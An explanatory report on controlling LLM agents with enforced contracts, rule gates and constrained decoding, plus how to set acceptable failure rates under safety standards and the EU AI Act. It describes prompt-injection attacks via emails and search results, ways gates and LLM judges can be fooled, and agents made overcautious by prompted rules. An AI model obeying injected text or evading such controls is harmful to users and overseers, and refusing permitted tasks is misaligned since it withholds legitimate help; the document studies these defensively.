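In the travel example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email, because neither call has a valid proof.

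The compliance theorem states that once the contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The contract starts in a compliant state, and each control step or approved call keeps it compliant, so it never leaves compliance. The theorem involves no distribution of inputs, which is why an attacker's choice of inputs makes no difference. It rests on four assumptions:

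- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include every state that the tools can actually produce.
- The control steps start the contract in a compliant state and keep it compliant.
- The Airlock runs its procedure as specified.

These assumptions guarantee only that the recorded state complies. Protecting the real world also requires that the records describe it correctly and that the clauses capture what the parties wanted. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would permit a useless trip. If agents also cannot bypass the Airlock, the guarantee extends to all of them, including malicious ones.

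The assumptions may still be false. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list each one and record whether they have proved it, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk, or accepted the risk.

The paper's mathematics has been checked in Lean, but the paper does not report how often agents find the proofs in time, or at what cost. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job, since an agent that never finds a proof doesn't break the contract.

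### Automata and constrained decoding

Many of the shop's rules are simple enough for a program to check without a proof from the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents one such gate, ContrAgent. An engineer, usually with a language model's help, writes the rules in a temporal logic. The rules refer to facts that software can read from the agent's actions, such as which tool it called, with what amount, and how many times.

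ContrAgent turns each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks only what the rule needs. For the rule "no refund before approval", the automaton records whether approval has occurred. Before each tool call, ContrAgent checks whether the call would break a rule in a way that no later action could fix. If so, it blocks the call and tells the agent what to do instead, such as checking the policy first. It cannot force an action that has no deadline, such as an eventual confirmation email, but at the end of the session it reminds the agent of anything outstanding.

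Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
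| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Prompting made the agent overcautious, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but it completed fewer of the permitted tasks (68%). Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be useful.

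Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, can intervene earlier, while the model is still writing the tool call. A typical rule requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas, and an automatic solver checks whether the past calls plus the new one could still lead to a compliant session. If they couldn't, Agent-C goes back to the offending part of the call, such as the tool's name or the amount, and makes the model sample again with a penalty on the rejected choice.

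This technique, called constrained decoding, needs the model's token probabilities, as BEAVER does. With closed models, Agent-C therefore rejects the whole call if it is noncompliant and asks for a new one. If it gets no compliant call after a set number of attempts, it returns an error and takes no action.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record stays compliant after any call Agent-C allows. In the tests, every agent using Agent-C followed the policy on every task, including the adversarial ones. Because the theorem implies a perfect score, this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The effect on usefulness was harder to predict, but in the simulated shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from completing 76.5% of ordinary tasks within the policy to 80.5%, probably because a blocked agent can look for a permitted route.

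Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complied perfectly under both constrained decoding and repeated requests. With constrained decoding, the agent completed 42% of the shop tasks, compared with 37% for repeated requests, and generated 40% fewer tokens. With a larger Qwen model, ordinary tasks took 44% longer under Agent-C than with no safeguard.

### What a gate cannot check

A gate enforces only the rules that someone has written for it. In one test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that used text hidden in emails or search results to try to take control of an agent. ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and the attack either only distracted the agent or worked through its written reply. In the remaining missed attacks, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

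Incomplete rules are a problem even without an attacker. ContrAgent's contracts detected only 75% of 5,435 recorded customer-service runs that broke a rule. Xiao and colleagues found that reading the tool results perfectly would have raised the detection rate by 0.3 percentage points, and they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

A gate also depends on accurate information about the environment. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a check. If a colleague approves a refund on the same order during the check, Agent-C could let through a second refund that exceeds the limit. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report the agent's actions correctly.

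Strict enforcement can also interfere with useful work. In another set of customer-service tests, the written policies prohibited an agent from sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs where it reached the right result. A gate that strictly enforced the rule would have interrupted almost all of those runs, and customers might not have noticed any benefit.

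A program can't determine from a list of tool calls whether a reply is polite, accurate or good advice. These are matters of judgement, so Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" to decide them, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt. The Airlock can then guarantee that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. They acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a favorable rating, so an attacker who can't bypass the Airlock may still be able to fool the expert.

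### Exact rules for some things, thresholds for the rest

The strengths of the two approaches suggest combining them, with exact enforcement for hard rules that a program can check and probability thresholds for everything else. Bensalem and colleagues come closest to arguing for this. In their three-layer design, the check on current conditions gives a definite yes or no for each input, partly so that auditors can retrace the decision, but they say a guarantee about a whole population of inputs still has to be probabilistic. Xiao and colleagues favor exact rules but also say that harmful content in free text needs a separate check.

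The shop could divide its rules like this:

| Rule | Method | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved refunds total at most $200 per order | Gate before payment | The order records are wrong or out of date |
| Only the customer who placed an order can see its details | Gate on the tool that opens orders | Someone has stolen the customer's login |
| Every refund request gets a decision within five replies | Software sends undecided cases to a human before the deadline | No human is available |
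| Replies are polite | Thresholds p, δ and k, measured over whole sessions | Hostile customers provoke more rude replies than the test did |
| Advice is accurate | Threshold p, with people checking a sample | The reviewers miss errors |

Bhardwaj's contracts already separate hard rules from soft ones, so they would suit this design. The main change would be to make the software block hard violations rather than only record them, as it did in his experiments. The shop would also need a minimum success rate for legitimate requests.

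Attackers will probably concentrate on the rules without a gate, so the shop should measure compliance with those rules separately for ordinary and hostile sessions. Some permanent harms depend on facts that no program can check, such as whether a customer's complaint is genuine. The shop can require human approval for large refunds and use the gate to cap the daily total of small ones. The agent will still accept some false complaints, but the cap limits the money lost to them.

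## Who decides what failure rate is acceptable?

A gate can enforce the shop's refund limit exactly, but someone still has to choose thresholds for politeness and good advice. A test can show whether an agent meets a p of 0.99, but whether 0.99 is good enough depends on how much harm a breach does, how often breaches will happen and who suffers from them. Bhardwaj's example of a company that requires p ≥ 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3 doesn't include a calculation of these factors, and his theorems couldn't provide one.

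### From harm to a threshold

Suppose the shop has no gate yet. A session with an unapproved refund costs it $500 on average, and it is willing to lose $50,000 a year this way, so it can afford 100 such sessions. If N is the number of sessions in a year, h the harm per session with a breach and B the yearly limit on losses, the expected loss is N × (1 − p) × h. Keeping that within the limit requires:

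p ≥ 1 − B / (N × h)

| Sessions per year | Required p for a loss of at most $50,000 | Expected loss if p stays at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | $500 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | $5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | $50,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99999 | $500,000 |

With a fixed limit on losses, ten times the traffic requires one more nine. (The evidence needed grows at the same rate: a test with no breaches has to cover about 3% of a year's sessions at every volume in the table.)

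A shop that grew tenfold might instead accept ten times the loss, since its income would have grown too. A budget of five cents per session gives a p of 0.9999 at any volume. Such a budget is reasonable when the shop is risking its own money, but harder to defend when breaches hurt customers, because the agent would then harm ten times as many people.

The harm per breach matters just as much as the volume. If the shop values the harm from leaking a customer's address at $50,000, the same budget allows one leak a year, so p must be 0.999999 over a million sessions. Even then, about a quarter of years would have two or more leaks. The affected customer might value the harm much more highly than the shop did.

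Choosing δ and k involves similar judgements. The agent in the earlier recovery example gave about nine rude replies per 100-step session. If each one costs the shop 80 cents in lost business, a session costs it about $7.20. Extending the recovery window from three steps to seven raises the share of sessions that meet every deadline from 57% to more than 95%, but the loss is $7.20 either way. The tolerance δ has a different weakness because it counts all soft rules equally. With ten rules and a δ of 0.1, the agent may break either the rule against curt replies or the rule against misquoting the return deadline, although breaking the second could cost a customer far more.

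The recovery window comes from Bhardwaj's first preprint. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues say this window makes contracts usable for systems that are stochastic by design. That is a good reason to have a window, but it doesn't settle how long the window should be, for example when a system is rude to a customer.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design protective equipment for factories and chemical plants have worked with tolerable failure rates for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets one range of tolerable failure for equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and another for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

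| Level | Chance of failing when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that, without a relief valve, pressure in a tank would cause an explosion once every ten years, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most one time in 500, which falls within SIL 2. The table turns a tolerable risk into a level, but the company first has to decide what risk is tolerable.

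According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires a more rigorous development process, and the standards contain tables of suitable methods for each level. A low measured failure rate would therefore not be enough to earn an agent a SIL.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a way to apply the hourly limits to learned software. If L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of requests per hour, the probability P of a safe output must satisfy:

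P > 1 − L / D

This is the shop's formula with failures in place of dollars. An agent that answers a million questions a year about medicine doses handles about 114 an hour. Even at SIL 1, the least demanding level, it could give at most one dangerous answer in about 11 million, or one every 11 years. To support that rate at 95% confidence, a company would need about 34 million answers with no dangerous ones, or 34 years of traffic.

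Experts disagree about whether such figures make sense for software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) cites two standards on this question. According to MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best". According to DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way they can for random hardware failures. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out by testing other valves, but a mistake in a conventional program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The paper still uses the levels as a rough guide to the order of magnitude that AI designers should aim for.

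*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises an objection specific to AI. IEC 61508 assumes that software is deterministic, so that a sufficiently careful development process can reduce its errors to an acceptable level. Software that behaves randomly adds random failures, which the standard's software requirements were not designed to control. Proving safety through use is hardly practical either, since SIL 4 would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single system. (The paper's figure for SIL 1, 3 million hours, looks ten times too high, because a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs about 300,000.)

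In the proposal for learned components, the same randomness is a reason to use failure rates. A learned component resembles a sensor, whose readings vary with its surroundings, and a technical specification for safety-related sensors already sets limits on the probability of a dangerous reading.

The comparison with sensors works quite well for a language model given one fixed input, because sampling then produces a genuine failure rate. It works less well for a deployed agent, whose overall failure rate depends on what people ask it. Some of those people look for requests that make it fail, which rarely happens with sensors.

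### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Software that screens job applications would generally count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

The Act explicitly allows for probabilities. Article 9(8), in the version on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A provider that has to set its threshold before testing cannot lower p to match a disappointing result. Article 9 also requires that the tests ensure consistent performance, and that the risk remaining after all precautions, from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

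Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them, and the system should be resilient to errors and faults.

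Neither article gives a number or specifies what the probability applies to. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and an employer uses screening software on 200 applications for each job. If the threshold applies to each application, software that just meets it makes two mistakes per job on average and, assuming errors are independent, gets every application right for only 13% of jobs. If the threshold applies to each job, the software needs a success rate of about 0.99995 per application. The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" fits both readings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness.

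These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

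The standards could have supplied the missing numbers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including risk management, accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove that the system breaks the law.

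EN 18286, the first of these standards to appear, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard.

The standard most relevant to p is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and tells providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. The public consultation in Germany runs until 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's page on the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026).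 To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a positive consultation. Any comments would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

If the draft does not change, the company that sells a system will choose the acceptable failure rate and have to justify it. Two companies with similar software for screening job applicants could choose quite different rates. An authority could challenge either rate, but the applicants, who bear most of the harm, have no direct say.

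The Act also leaves open whether recovering from an error affects compliance. Article 9 requires providers to mitigate, where appropriate, risks they cannot eliminate. A provider could argue that quick recovery makes the remaining risk more acceptable, because a mistake that the software corrects before an employer acts on it probably does less harm. But neither article sets a deadline for recovery or allows a provider to count a corrected error as compliance.

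The Omnibus mentions correction more directly, in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also cover a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These safeguards must both reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that someone observes or reports. This kind of correction differs from a recovery window, which concerns what the agent itself does in its next few steps.

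### When a single breach is unlawful

Whether a high compliance rate helps a company legally depends on the duty. Some duties must be met in every case. If an agent refuses a refund that a customer is legally owed, the shop has violated that customer's right, even if it paid the other 9,999 customers correctly. Other duties require reasonable care or adequate safeguards, and some require only that a company follow a certain process.

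| What the law requires | Example | What a high measured p can show |
|---|---|---|
| No breach at all | Paying a refund that the customer is legally owed | How many claims to expect, but not that any one refusal was lawful |
| Reasonable care or adequate safeguards | The new ban on systems that generate sexual images | That the safeguards work well, as one part of the evidence |
| A process | Testing a high-risk system against thresholds set in advance | That the company ran the tests and what it found |

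For the new ban, the Omnibus counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider could use a measured failure rate as evidence of this, and one forbidden image would not automatically put its system under the ban. But the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws, including criminal law, that the same conduct may violate, and the regulation preserves people's remedies under national law. A provider with adequate safeguards under the AI Act could therefore still face a claim from the person in the image.

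Even when the law requires only reasonable care, a company can be held liable for a single conversation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A low error rate might help a company defend against such a claim, but the customer who relied on the wrong answer would still have been misinformed.

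A written threshold could count against a company. If the shop sets p at 0.99 for a rule about personal data and handles a million sessions a year, its own documents show that it was prepared to accept up to 10,000 sessions with a breach. A court might reasonably ask why it didn't build a gate instead.

### Error budgets

Companies that run large websites already manage failure with a target and an allowance. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target such as "the site is available 99.9% of the time over 30 days". The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes, is the error budget. Engineers can release new features until they use up the budget, and then they work on reliability instead.

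The shop could manage its agent's tone in the same way. With a million sessions a year and a p of 0.99, it could allow about 830 bad sessions a month. If a new prompt used up 400 of them in the first week, the shop would go back to the old prompt. This gives p a practical consequence that a certificate from a pre-launch test does not. The team also has to agree on its response before anything goes wrong.

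The comparison is limited because a web server usually reports its failures through error codes and time-outs, while a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is rude or misleading. If the judge misses half of the bad sessions, the shop could have twice as many as it allows without noticing.

Failed page loads are also mostly alike, and the user can try again. An error budget that counted a curt reply and a leaked address as one failure each would let the shop leak more addresses if it sent fewer curt replies. Separate budgets would prevent this, but a budget for leaked addresses would permit some leaks, which the law might not allow.

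A monthly total also doesn't show which customers the failures affect. If 1% of the shop's customers write in Polish and the agent is rude only to them, it still meets a p of 0.99. The shop would therefore need a separate target for each group of customers the agent might be failing.
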